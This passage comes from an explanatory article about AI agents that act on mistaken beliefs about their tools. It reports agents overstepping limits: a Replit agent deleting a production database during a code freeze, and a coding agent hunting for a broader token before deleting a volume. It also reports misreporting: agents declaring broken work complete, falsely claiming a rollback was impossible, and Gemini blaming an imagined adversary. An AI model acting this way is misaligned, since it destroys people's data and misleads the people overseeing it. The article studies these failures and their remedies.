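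The same thread counts against part of Railway's own explanation. In the company's post on the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that a human who runs a command knows why they are running it, whereas an agent works from an interpretation that can drift. The earlier customer knew why they were deleting a volume and still picked the wrong one. Abdelwahab adds that agents often have a wrong model of the difference between production and staging, which is close to the idea of a folk theory.

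### Where Crane and Railway disagree

Crane wrote his post just over 30 hours after the deletion, when the newest backup he could use was three months old. He says Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, and quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". According to Abdelwahab, the API call also deleted the backup entries, which made the backups look unavailable, and Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters. Railway then recovered the database, which took two days according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Abdelwahab does not say which copy the engineers restored.

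The recovery settles the main question in Railway's favour, since the data still existed. Early coverage is out of date where it describes up to three months of records as permanently lost, as Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* does. The deletion still caused harm before the data was recovered, as Crane spent a day helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while people were arriving to collect cars.

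They also disagree about tokens. Crane says that every Railway token has full control. Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, limited to a single workspace, project or environment. He says that PocketOS had the widest kind because Railway's setup process didn't make the choice clear. If Abdelwahab is right, Crane could have created a token that worked only in staging. But none of the tokens he describes is limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. He mentions finer permissions only for apps that act on a user's behalf.

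After the incident, Railway gave API deletions the same 48-hour undo period as dashboard deletions. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make the choice of token clearer.

### A folder that Gemini CLI never created

Gemini CLI is an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was trying it out, asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents to a new one. The published accounts are all based on Gupta's transcript and his analysis of it. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* quotes a report by Mashable, which asked Google for comment and got no response.

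WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) explains how the files were lost. The commands below are simplified, with the new folder placed beside the old one.

1. `mkdir ..\new` should have created a folder called `new`. It failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed.
2. `move a.txt ..\new` puts the file into the folder if there is one. If nothing called `new` exists, Windows moves the file to that location and renames it `new`.
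3. `move b.txt ..\new` then gives the second file the same name and overwrites the first. Each later file replaces the one before it.
4. The agent listed the old folder, found no files there and declared this stage complete. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, who read the transcript, describes this last step.

The listing could not have revealed the mistake, because both explanations predicted an empty folder.

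| What happened to the files | Old folder | New location |
|---|---|---|
| They moved into a new folder | Empty | A folder containing all the files |
| They overwrote one another | Empty | A single file |

The agent checked a location that would look the same whether its guess was right or wrong, which is like trying the same two objects on the blicket machine again. Listing the new location would have shown whether the guess was right, and doing so straight after `mkdir` would have saved every file.

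It isn't clear how much warning the agent had. It later wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently". If the command returned no error, it was reasonable at first to assume that it had worked. Moving all the files without checking their destination was much less reasonable.

### Replit's rollback

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs an online community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's agent. During a code freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing, it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data.

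The deletion is weak evidence that the agent had a wrong theory of the platform, because it may have ignored its instructions. According to Lemkin's posts in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025), the agent was wrong about the platform afterwards, when it told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Nobody has reported whether the agent had that page in its context.

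This kind of pessimism can make a temporary loss permanent if the user gives up or lets the undo period expire. The rollback also discards any other changes made after the chosen point, but Lemkin had far more to lose by not trying it. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

### What a confession proves

Crane presents the agent's confession as the agent "on the record". It contains several kinds of claim, which need different evidence.

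Some of the agent's admissions can be checked against the log, such as that it didn't read Railway's documentation first. Others concern its instructions. The agent says it broke a rule against destructive or irreversible "git commands" (git is a program that tracks versions of code). A request to Railway's API is not a git command, so the agent stretched the rule afterwards to cover what it had done. That is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, but it makes the breach look more clear-cut than it was.

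The agent's claim that it guessed the deletion would affect only staging is harder to check, because Crane published the command and the confession but not the reasoning trace from before the call. The confession also opens by quoting an order, in capitals, never to guess, so the word "guess" was already in the model's context when it wrote its explanation.

The other agents' explanations were no more dependable. Gemini CLI wrote that its commands had sent the files to an "unknown location", according to a comment in a frontpage discussion thread, but in Gupta's analysis the files overwrote each other. Replit's agent said that it "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. That explanation describes the agent's behaviour in human terms but gives no testable cause. All three agents blamed themselves, unlike Gemini 2.5 Pro in the AI Village, which tended to blame its environment.

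Research gives several reasons to be cautious about models' explanations of their own decisions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model writes an explanation by the same process as any other text, without access to information about how it reached its decision. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which models used hints planted in their prompts but acknowledged this in only a minority of their reasoning traces. The book compares this with classic experiments in which people confidently explained their choices with reasons that demonstrably had not caused them.

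Self-criticism isn't a sign of better judgement either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could identify a teenager's writing, then told them the truth and asked them to explain their answers. The most self-critical model used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 explanations, and its judgements were also the most influenced by stereotypes. This shows that fluent self-criticism is no reason to trust a model's next judgement. It doesn't quite support the paper's conclusion that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of what happened, because a model that relied on stereotypes and reported doing so described itself correctly.

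An agent's later report can also include knowledge that it didn't use when making the decision. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined agents moving through a small world of walls, doors and keys. In three cases, an agent walked into a wall, yet the model correctly reported that the way was blocked when the researchers asked it separately about the same situation. Three cases are very few, but they show why Opus 4.6's list of the checks it had skipped proves little about what it considered before the call.

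*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents' ordinary reports of their work mentioned only about one action in eleven. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report leaned towards that plan. An explanation given after an angry question might lean towards the broken rules instead, though the study did not test this.

Some evidence suggests that models can report accurately on themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the results on models' access to their own states mixed, and cites work in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour seemed to use information that an outside observer lacked. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), models trained to explain their behaviour gave explanations that tracked later changes in that behaviour, even though the training explanations stayed the same. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*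 (2026), accurate self-reports emerged without direct training, but much later than the behaviour they described. These researchers could compare many reports with many decisions. Nobody has done this for the PocketOS agent, and its single confession isn't enough to make the comparison.

The agent probably treated the volume as part of staging. The best evidence is that deleting the volume makes sense as a repair to staging only if the volume belonged there. The agent may never have considered the question explicitly, though, and the confession is weak evidence either way.

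A better test would recreate the situation on a copy of the system with fake data and run the model many times from just before the call. In half the runs, the volume's name would identify it as production. If the agent deleted the volume much less often in those runs, its action depended on mistaking the volume for a staging one. If the name made no difference, the wrong guess was probably not the cause.

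The distinction matters most for agents that save explanations as lessons, because a log of what the tools returned is a safer source than the agent's own account of its failure. *Honest Lying* (2026) studied agents that wrote notes on why they had failed and read them before trying again. Some notes contained false diagnoses, and the agents kept acting on them despite contrary evidence. When a program extracted the failure signals from the log instead, the share of notes that mentioned the correct object rose from 0% to 86%.

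### When a check is worth its cost

An agent can't check everything, since each check takes time and money. A check is worth making if

$$d \, p \, L > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the guess is wrong, $L$ is the loss if it is, $c$ is the cost of the check and $d$ is the share of wrong guesses that the check would catch. For Gemini CLI's listing of the old folder, $d$ was zero, so that check was worthless however little it cost.

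In an invented example, suppose an agent wants to delete a volume that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of holding live data, and losing that data would cost $50,000. Looking up which service uses the volume costs 5 cents, and asking a person costs $5 of their time. For simplicity, assume both checks catch every mistake.

An undo period changes the loss. Suppose that someone notices 95% of wrong deletions in time and restores the data for $200, while the remaining 5% still cost the full $50,000. The average loss from a wrong deletion is then

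$$0.95 \times 200 + 0.05 \times 50{,}000 = 2{,}690 \text{ dollars}.$$

| Deletion (invented figures) | Average loss if wrong | Expected loss per deletion | Look it up for $0.05? | Ask a person for $5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, no undo | $50,000 | $50 | Yes | Yes |
| Volume, 48-hour undo | $2,690 | $2.69 | Yes | No |
| Temporary file | $1 | $0.001 | No | No |

In this example, the undo period makes it reasonable to let the agent delete volumes without asking a person, but the agent should still check them first.

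An agent that is wrong about a tool is likely to estimate $p$, its chance of error, as close to zero, and will skip the check when it needs it most. With these figures, though, it should inspect a volume it can't restore unless $p$ is below 0.05/50,000, or one in a million. No agent has grounds for that much confidence about a volume it hasn't inspected, so a fixed rule to inspect before every permanent deletion is safer than estimating $p$ each time.

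Pauses and data loss also affect different people. A developer notices every pause for a check, but the loss at PocketOS fell largely on rental firms that had never chosen to use an agent. Someone who sets up an agent for speed can easily give too little weight to $L$.

### Careful agents, narrow permissions and undo

The most direct remedy is an agent that checks. The best evidence of how much this might help comes from *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, in which Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports from 2024 to 2026 of agents misusing their access to files. Some of the reports describe security weaknesses rather than damage. In 68% of the 152 cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, though an agent has to notice damage before it can repair it or warn the user.

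Only 27 of the 290 reports involved a command that didn't do what the model expected or had the wrong target. In 76, the model pursued the wrong objective, and in 50 it extended the task too far. The categories overlap, and some of the 50 may involve wrong guesses about scope, as happened at PocketOS. Public reports are not a random sample of failures. Still, these counts suggest that a better understanding of tools would prevent only a minority of such incidents.

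Written rules are unreliable too. In 38 reports, the model broke a relevant instruction that was in its context, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of context. Zhong and colleagues point out that better models won't fix the second problem as long as the context is finite. They conclude that prompts can't reliably enforce limits, which is also Crane's view.

Requiring a person's approval helps only if the person reads the request and can judge it. In 80 reports, users had approved actions automatically or out of fatigue, and in 31 the request didn't make the effect clear. Fortune (2026) reports that some programmers let Anthropic's Claude Code make more decisions alone because it saves time. Crane wants deletions to require a confirmation that an agent can't supply itself, such as an approval sent by text message. A confirmation would help more if it named the service using the volume,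 because that could correct a wrong guess before it caused harm.

Permissions can prevent damage even when the agent and its user are both mistaken. If the token in the PocketOS case had worked only in staging, the deletion would have failed with an error. But this agent searched the computer for a token after a credential problem, so a narrow token protects little if the agent can find a broader one. Railway's newer connection for agents avoids keeping tokens on the user's computer and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target, so Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. Replit now separates development and production databases automatically.

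An undo period helps no matter which guess was wrong, and the company doesn't need to know how the agent reasons. The idea isn't new. The software company Atlassian promised "soft deletes", which keep deleted data recoverable for a time, in its review of an outage that didn't involve AI agents.

Railway's 48-hour undo period doesn't cover every kind of loss. A reply to muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, explains that it covers deleted volumes but not wiped ones. It also doesn't cover a command that removes data inside a database and leaves the volume in place, as happened to docrocket-mad in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. No undo period can make a leaked password secret again. Users also have to notice the damage in time, and in about a tenth of the cases where Zhong and colleagues knew when users noticed, it was only later.

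Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that combines these remedies. It holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them, shows what has changed and lets the agent go back to an earlier state. It also asks permission before the agent opens some files. In 11 tasks where a command had hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as before, and interrupted the user less.

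The test was small, with eleven tasks devised by the system's own designers. YoloFS also couldn't have reversed a deletion on Railway's servers, though it might have prompted for approval before the agent opened the file with the token. The eight recoveries are still encouraging, because these agents were not specially trained to be careful. They could see what their commands had done and had a way to undo it.

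The undo period that Railway added later would have been the best single protection for PocketOS, because it would have made the deletion recoverable even if nobody corrected the agent's guess or Crane's. But people and agents also need to know that an undo exists, as Lemkin's experience with Replit's rollback shows. When a customer deletes a volume through the dashboard, Railway emails them a link to restore it. An API could include the same link and deadline in its response to a deletion, so that the agent would read them before telling the user that the data was gone.

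## Gemini 2.5 Pro in the AI Village

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, acted for much of a year as if its computer were broken, while the coding agents that destroyed data acted on guesses that lasted only minutes. By June 2026, it was attributing the problems to a hostile adversary. This happened in public, so outsiders could follow the theory from month to month.

The AI Village is an experiment by AI Digest in which models from several companies work side by side for months. According to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, each agent has its own Linux computer, internet access, a Google account and a place in a shared group chat, and the staff set a new goal every one to four weeks. The agents mostly work by clicking and typing on a screen, as a person would. They keep written memories from one day to the next, and anyone can read these on the Village's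 website along with the chat and a version of each agent's reasoning.

### From misclicks to an adversary

In late June 2025 the AI Village staff told four agents to open online shops and compete for profit. *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro with corrections from the staff, lists what went wrong. A "Publish" button did nothing, and the drawing program XPaint opened whenever Gemini tried to continue. Gemini lost access to its files, and then its terminal and browser failed.

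On 9 July, Gemini published a plea for help on a public blogging site. Carrigan quotes it at length in *The coming deluge of desperate messages from trapped LLMs*. Gemini blamed "a fundamentally broken environment" and said it could not contact the administrators, but it had already emailed the help desk and ignored the reply. On 10 July, a staff member found that Gemini was clicking in the wrong places because it was misusing the function that locates buttons on the screen.

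The staff attributed most of the "bugs" to such mistakes, but they confirmed that the software connecting Gemini to its terminal had been faulty at one point, so at least one real fault supported the theory. Gemini should still have doubted it when XPaint opened, because a drawing program is much more likely to open from a click on the wrong icon than from a dead button on a website.

In its own account, Gemini repeats the staff's diagnosis and, a few lines later, blames "more bugs on other platforms". It also thought nobody had visited its shop, which had been open since early July and had made four sales.

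Over the following months, Gemini began to name the faults. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by Kozobarich and Horwitz, lists several of these names, including "Schrodinger's Repository" and "the Seven Layers of Validation Hell". Another, the "chat-to-calculator bug", began when Gemini clicked on a chat icon that did not exist and the calculator opened. Kozobarich and Horwitz are regular viewers who are not affiliated with the project, and they call their notes far from rigorous. In one week-long session led by Gemini, the agents documented 26 bugs.

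On 9 December 2025 the Village's director told the agents that their problems were mainly user error. Gemini recorded this in its memory as "The Great Misinterpretation" and described the named failures as "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes". Ten days later it was reporting "game-breaking bugs" in a chess tournament. *Why AI Systems Can't Help Developing Personalities* (Pillay, 2026) recounts that when the staff suggested working around the bugs, Gemini withdrew and appointed itself the Village's historian.

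By June 2026 Gemini's theory had changed. *Saving Gemini* (Tekofsky, 2026) quotes a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" in which Gemini claimed "irrefutable proof" of a "hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system". The goal that week was to play text games. *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (AI Digest, 2026) reports that Gemini did not officially play its game, but reported "systemic hostile attacks" 58 times.

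An adversary is much harder to rule out than a bug, because an intelligent enemy can let some things through, whereas a broken button should fail for everyone. When a web search for firewall software worked, which was evidence against a blockade, Gemini wrote that its wording had "successfully bypassed the network blockade" and that the enemy must be filtering by keyword.

Gemini's belief fits the term "folk theory" better than most of the agents' guesses described so far, though none of these writers calls it that. Gemini used it to explain many different events and make predictions, and it guided what Gemini did for months.

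### Telling a bug from a misclick

An agent whose click fails has to decide between two explanations. Bayes' rule gives the odds after some new evidence $E$:

$$\frac{P(\text{bug} \mid E)}{P(\text{misclick} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{bug})}{P(\text{misclick})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{bug})}{P(E \mid \text{misclick})}.$$

In a hypothetical example, bugs cause one in 20 of an agent's failed clicks and misclicks cause the rest, so a well-informed agent starts by assuming a 5% chance that a new failure is a bug. A second agent has wrongly logged many misclicks as bugs. Its notes list 16 of its last 20 failures as bugs, so it starts by assuming an 80% chance.

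| What happens next | Chance of this if bug | Chance of this if misclick | Agent starting at 5% | Agent starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent clicks the same spot again and fails | 0.98 | 0.90 | 5.4% | 81% |
| Another agent tries and fails | 0.95 | 0.10 | 33% | 97% |
| Another agent tries and succeeds | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.3% | 18% |

Clicking again provides almost no evidence about which explanation is right, because both predict another failure. Ten more clicks on the same spot would only repeat the same mistake, even if they look like ten pieces of evidence in the agent's log. A second agent's attempt can distinguish between the explanations. If it succeeded, even the agent with the bad notes would lower its confidence that the tool is at fault from 80% to 18%.

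The test works best on the same computer. If another agent succeeds on its own machine, the website is fine, but the first agent's browser could still be broken. The second agent also has to find the button itself rather than copy the coordinates. If it runs on the same model, it may misclick the same way, and then 0.10 is too low.

Gemini 3 Pro, a later model in the Village, once arranged a test of this kind. The director had told the agents that Gemini models were "particularly prone to misinterpreting their mistakes this way", and Gemini 3 asked for a human volunteer to reproduce its bugs, which the volunteer could not do. According to Kozobarich and Horwitz, Gemini 3 then recorded in its memory that it had debunked the bugs itself, and left out the director. Its notes were now right about those bugs but omitted the general warning, which an agent needs to make an initial estimate of how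 likely the next failed click is to be its own mistake.

### The same failure, seen as one's own or another's

Gemini's habit could be peculiar to one model or common to many. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models, none from Google. The researchers had GPT-5.1 write 200 accounts of failures that could equally be the agent's fault or somebody else's. Each model judged every account twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer, and had to say whether the cause was internal or external to the agent.

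Social psychologists have found that people tend to blame circumstances for their own failures and character for other people's. The models showed some of this tendency. In the 100 cases where the agent had worked with another agent, each model changed between 23 and 31 verdicts from an external cause to an internal one when it became the reviewer, and between 3 and 10 in the other direction.

In the 100 cases with a human user, the models in both roles usually blamed the agent. GPT-5.1 did so 94 times. This fits the three coding agents, which blamed themselves when answering their users, so persistently blaming the computer, as Gemini did, does not seem to be a general habit of language models. But the models in this study had only been told that a failure was theirs and, unlike Gemini, had not spent weeks struggling to use a computer.

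The ambiguous cases have no right answer, so they cannot show which role judges better. Li and colleagues also built cases with a known cause: either an earlier step failed to supply the necessary evidence, or the agent received it and reasoned badly. Three open models identified the outcome correctly 44% to 53% of the time for financial questions and 34% to 48% for database queries. A small model trained to argue both sides first reached 71% and 61%. Many models are therefore poor at telling their own errors from missing inputs, whichever they tend to blame.

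### How notes kept the belief going

Tekofsky's 2025 review reports that Gemini logged repeated interface errors in its memory during the shop competition, and then expected the next misclick to be a system bug too. This is why the agent in the example started at 80%. Naming the supposed bug probably makes the problem worse, because an entry called the "chat-to-calculator bug" records the diagnosis but not the click that led to it. The next time the calculator opens, the agent can recognise a known fault but has no record of the original click to recheck.

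The Village has only one copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy would develop the same pattern. Nobody has reported trying it. Controlled experiments on other agents show that a false note can cause this kind of damage. In *Is this machine playing?*, researchers erased the false rule about throwing towers from one agent's notes and compared the edited agent with the original over five runs each. The edited agent built significantly taller towers.

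Replacing a wrong note about a tool is usually better than deleting it, though deletion works when the agent's default behavior is good enough. In *StateWise* (2026), a single wrong record made agents complete fewer tasks and take more unsafe actions. Removing the record reduced the harm, but performance stayed much closer to the level with the wrong record than to the level with the right one, because the agents lacked information they needed.

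Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, collected 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three without notes. A model judge traced 52% of them to a note that the agent had followed. In 20% the note was wrong, and in most of the others the agent misused a sound note or applied it where it did not belong. From one log, the agent drew the false rule that a household task was finished once an object was beside a lit lamp, although the log contradicted this.

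Lee and colleagues then linked each lesson to the full log behind it, so the agent could look up what had happened. Failures on tasks the agent normally solved without notes fell from 6.5% to 4.5%. Chance plays a large part here, since the same agent failed 9.7% of these tasks when it reran them without notes. Still, the links halved the number of such failures that came from wrong or misapplied lessons. For Gemini, a link from the calculator bug to the screenshot and coordinates of the original click would have served the same purpose.

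Even after a false lesson is deleted, an agent may draw the same conclusion again from logs of what it did while it believed the lesson. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this "error reproduction". The paper's evidence is a correlation between earlier and later lessons, so it is only suggestive. Its remedy is to store logs and outcomes, write fresh advice from them for each task, and then discard that advice. This gave the best results in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark.

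Something like error reproduction could explain why the director's correction lasted such a short time. Gemini recorded in its memory that the named bugs were its own mistakes, but it kept clicking in the wrong places, and every new failure looked like the old ones. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found a similar drift in a driving agent that stored all its runs, including flawed ones. The agent fell further and further behind a version with error-free records, but strict selection of what to store let it catch up.

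### How other agents came to believe it

Gemini's reports also changed what other agents did. Kozobarich and Horwitz watched the Claude models in the Village gradually stop trusting their own observations and stop attempting tasks they could have done. At one point the agents convinced themselves that the staff had not spoken to them for two months. Tekofsky, who helps run the Village, confirms that Gemini's claims led other agents to doubt their own computers. Earlier, OpenAI's o3 had invented a contact list of 93 people. Every agent came to believe it was real, and the group lost more than eight hours. The word "folk" also fits these beliefs because the agents picked them up from one another and held them as a group.

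In the Bayesian example, another agent's report is valuable evidence because that agent tried the button independently. A Claude agent's report adds much less evidence if it had already read about the bug and expected it. If it never tries the button, its report adds no evidence, so five agents repeating Gemini's report still amount to one observation.

Agents that stop trying a tool also stop getting evidence about whether it works. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of agents chose between two simulated servers. One had recovered from a failure, but a delayed status report still listed it as down. In groups that had so far used only the other server, none of 1,152 decisions went to the recovered one, even when the instructions reminded the agents how old the report was. Telling them that the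 server might recover helped a great deal with one layout of the report and hardly at all with another. When agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 instead saw a record of another agent's successful request, all of them used the recovered server.

Discussion among agents is a weaker safeguard. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied groups in which no agent meant to deceive but some had read a false passage, which is close to the situation in the Village. With one misinformed agent in three, debate did no better than a majority vote among agents that had never talked to each other. Debate beat voting only when most of the group was misinformed.

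How an agent presents itself may also affect whether others believe it. Kozobarich and Horwitz think the Claudes deferred to Gemini because it wrote in confident technical jargon. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) found that a small, older model accepted a plausible claim once about three of its ten peers endorsed it, if the prompt described them as experts. If the prompt described them as unreliable, it took more than nine. Once a simulated group agreed, the belief survived even after the researchers removed the agents that had been pushing it.

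*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same persistence in tests of ten models with 540 invented claims. Some agents had instructions to promote a claim, and the others could read messages, search a small simulated web and keep notes. Up to 96% of the others accepted the claims. Acceptance barely fell when the promoters left, because their articles and the other agents' notes remained. Corrections reduced acceptance from 84.4% to 27.8% at best. This suggests that removing Gemini from the Village would not have been enough to undo beliefs the Claudes had already written down.

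### Nine minutes of help

On 22 June 2026 the staff asked all the other agents to help Gemini and gave them a way to control its computer through a browser. The staff told the helpers to stay with what they thought was "logical and real".

Several agents told Gemini that there was no adversary, and others urged it not to dismantle its firewall. Claude Opus 4.6 pointed out that the blocked connections on Gemini's screen were ordinary firewall behaviour. GPT-5.4 checked the network itself and found that a download page Gemini thought was blocked loaded normally. The agents also proposed two harmless tests, fetching a web address with the `curl` command and doing a trial run of a software installation. Both succeeded, although the trial run downloads nothing, so it could have worked even behind a blockade. Gemini wrote that the combined result "conclusively disproves my network blockade hypothesis"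 and withdrew its claims about an adversary.

Tekofsky says the whole exchange took nine minutes. AI Digest's record lists the staff's message at 16:00 and shows the agents still arguing with Gemini at 17:04, so the nine minutes may cover only the decisive part. A Claude model wrote that record, which comes with a warning that it may contain errors.

The `curl` test was a good test because `curl` should fail if something is blocking the network. Gemini could still have answered that a clever enemy had let the request through, much as it had explained its successful web search, but it did not. The tests may not be what changed its mind, though, because fifteen agents were pressing it at once. An agent that gives way to a group might also do so when the group is wrong. Giving one copy of the agent only the test results and another copy only the group's opinion could separate the effect of the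 evidence from that of the pressure.

Gemini's reasoning can't settle this either, because viewers may have seen only a separate model's summary of it, as Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect. In the version viewers saw, Gemini often treated its problems as misclicks, yet it kept reporting bugs in its chat messages and memory. It may have known about the misclicks, or the summarising model may have supplied that explanation. Gemini's actions are clearer evidence, since it filed reports, quit a tournament and tried to take down a firewall, all of which fit a belief that the system was at fault.

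The other agents' correction was in Gemini's memory by the end of the day and was still there a week later. Gemini started working on the Village's goals again, but Tekofsky found it no better at them than before. Correcting its theory of the network had not made it more accurate with the mouse, so it kept making the misclicks that had contributed to the theory. It now blamed them on bugs instead of an enemy.

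AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a November 2026 profile by another Claude model, goes further and says the retraction "didn't hold for long". By then Gemini had reported that a website's search and filters were "completely broken", and it later conceded that its testing method was flawed. Twice it announced that all its code repositories had vanished, but it had misread the output of the command that lists them. According to the profile, some of Gemini's trouble with the browser and typing was real, but it blamed the tool before checking and backed down only when someone showed it the logs.

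## Tool descriptions on MCP servers

Gemini 2.5 Pro had to learn from experience how its computer behaved. An agent using a tool on an MCP server (a program that offers tools in the MCP format) can start from the developer's description. With better descriptions, agents might have to guess less.

### Two descriptions of one tool

Take the office room-booking function whose `length` counts half-hours. A hurried developer might describe it like this:

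> `book_room(room, start, length)`: Books a room.

A more careful one might write:

> `book_room(room_id, start, half_hours)` reserves a meeting room in the Leeds office and emails an invitation to the whole team. `room_id` comes from `list_rooms`. `start` is Leeds time, written like 2026-12-07T14:30. `half_hours` is a whole number from 1 to 8. The call fails if the room is taken. `move_booking` is the tool for moving a meeting, because `book_room` leaves the old booking in place.

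| | Guesses the first description leaves open | Guesses the second leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Does it reserve the room or only request it? | Can a manager overrule the reservation? |
| Inputs | Is `room` a name or a number? Which time zone and which unit? | Almost none for an ordinary booking |
| Limits | How long can a booking be? What happens if the room is taken? | How far ahead can one book? |
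| Side effects | Does anyone get a message? | Does a later cancellation send another email? |
| When not to use it | Can it move a meeting? | Do people keep some rooms free by custom? |

An agent could settle some of these questions by trying the function, but every trial booking would email the whole team. Descriptions are most useful for tools like this, where testing has consequences. The new parameter name also helps, because an agent that skims the text still has to write `half_hours` when it fills in the call. The changes add about 60 words, which stay in the agent's context while it works on the task.

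### What developers leave out

Most real descriptions are closer to the first example. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 856 tools on 103 servers. Three language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six criteria, and an average below 3 on any criterion counted as a defect. By this standard, 97.1% of the tools had at least one defect.

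| Defect | Share of tools |
|---|---|
| Limits not stated | 89.8% |
| No proper guidance on when or how to use the tool | 89.3% |
| Inputs poorly explained | 84.3% |
| Too short or incomplete | 79.1% |
| Examples missing or unhelpful | 77.9% |
| Purpose unclear | 56.0% |

The full description of one tool on PayPal's official server was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." Descriptions from companies were not detectably better than those from independent developers.

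Most of the descriptions are incomplete, but the 97.1% doesn't mean that nearly all of them mislead agents, because an agent can often fill the gaps correctly. It will probably guess what an invoice link is, for example, but is less likely to know whether creating one also sends the invoice to the customer. The scoring is also strict. It penalises missing examples, even though the same study found that removing examples did no detectable harm. Still, ignoring examples raises the number of tools without a defect only from 25 to 26.

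A larger survey from the same month, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, covers 10,831 servers collected in March 2025. It sets four standards:

- accuracy, meaning that the text matches the code
- functionality, meaning that the text makes clear what the tool is for and when to use it
- completeness, which covers inputs, return values and side effects
- conciseness.

GPT-4o-mini compared descriptions with code, and the researchers sorted the problems it found into 18 types. The most common was a repeated tool name, with 7,894 cases, which matters only when an agent has both tools, for example two called `read_file`. In 3,449 cases, the description gave an input the wrong meaning, which is worse than giving no meaning because the agent has no reason to doubt it. There were also 3,093 cases in which the description omitted what the tool returns and 773 in which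 it omitted side effects.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, looked specifically for such mismatches. They write $\Phi$ for what a tool does and $\Psi$ for its effects on its surroundings. A description is inconsistent with the code if

$$\Phi_{\text{claim}} \neq \Phi_{\text{act}} \quad \text{or} \quad \Psi_{\text{act}} \nsubseteq \Psi_{\text{claim}}.$$

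The first condition means the tool does something other than what its description promises. The second means it has an effect the description doesn't mention. A warning about an effect that never happens doesn't count. This exclusion makes sense for agents because a needless warning leads to an extra check, while a missing one can result in someone losing data.

In the paper's illustration, a developer describes a tool as a weather query. The code also saves the city in a local history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have had good reasons for all this, but an agent that relies on the description will believe it is only looking something up.

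To find real cases, Shi and colleagues had a language model compare the description and code of 19,200 tools. Because models tend to go along with a question's wording, the researchers asked separately whether the two agreed and whether they disagreed, then used a third question to settle conflicting answers. They found inconsistencies in 9.93% of the tools. Descriptions that overstated what a tool does were especially common, as when a description says the tool searches local and cloud files but the code searches only local ones.

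Some mismatches arise when a developer changes a tool's code but forgets to update its description, and a longer description has more statements to keep up to date. *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents also trust deliberately falsified descriptions.

### Getting chosen

When several tools could do a job, an agent has to pick one based on their descriptions. Wang and colleagues put together ten groups of five real servers, where all the servers in a group did the same thing, such as managing calendars. In each group they rewrote one server's description to meet their four standards and left the other four descriptions unchanged. GPT-4o-mini then chose a server for each of 1,000 requests.

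It chose the rewritten one 72% of the time. Random choice would give 20%, so the increase is

$$\frac{72 - 20}{20} = 2.6,$$

which is the paper's 260%. The comparison is with chance, though, and not with how often GPT-4o-mini chose the same server before the rewrite. If that server was already popular, the rewrite achieved less than the figure suggests. The advantage was largest for vague requests, at 78%, and fell to 68% for detailed ones.

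A second experiment varied one standard at a time. Better functionality raised the chance of selection by 11.6 percentage points, accuracy by 8.8, completeness by 5.9 and conciseness by 1.5. The accuracy result is odd because the model saw only the text and could not tell whether it was true. The model was probably responding to more specific wording, in which case a specific falsehood might have raised the chance of selection just as much.

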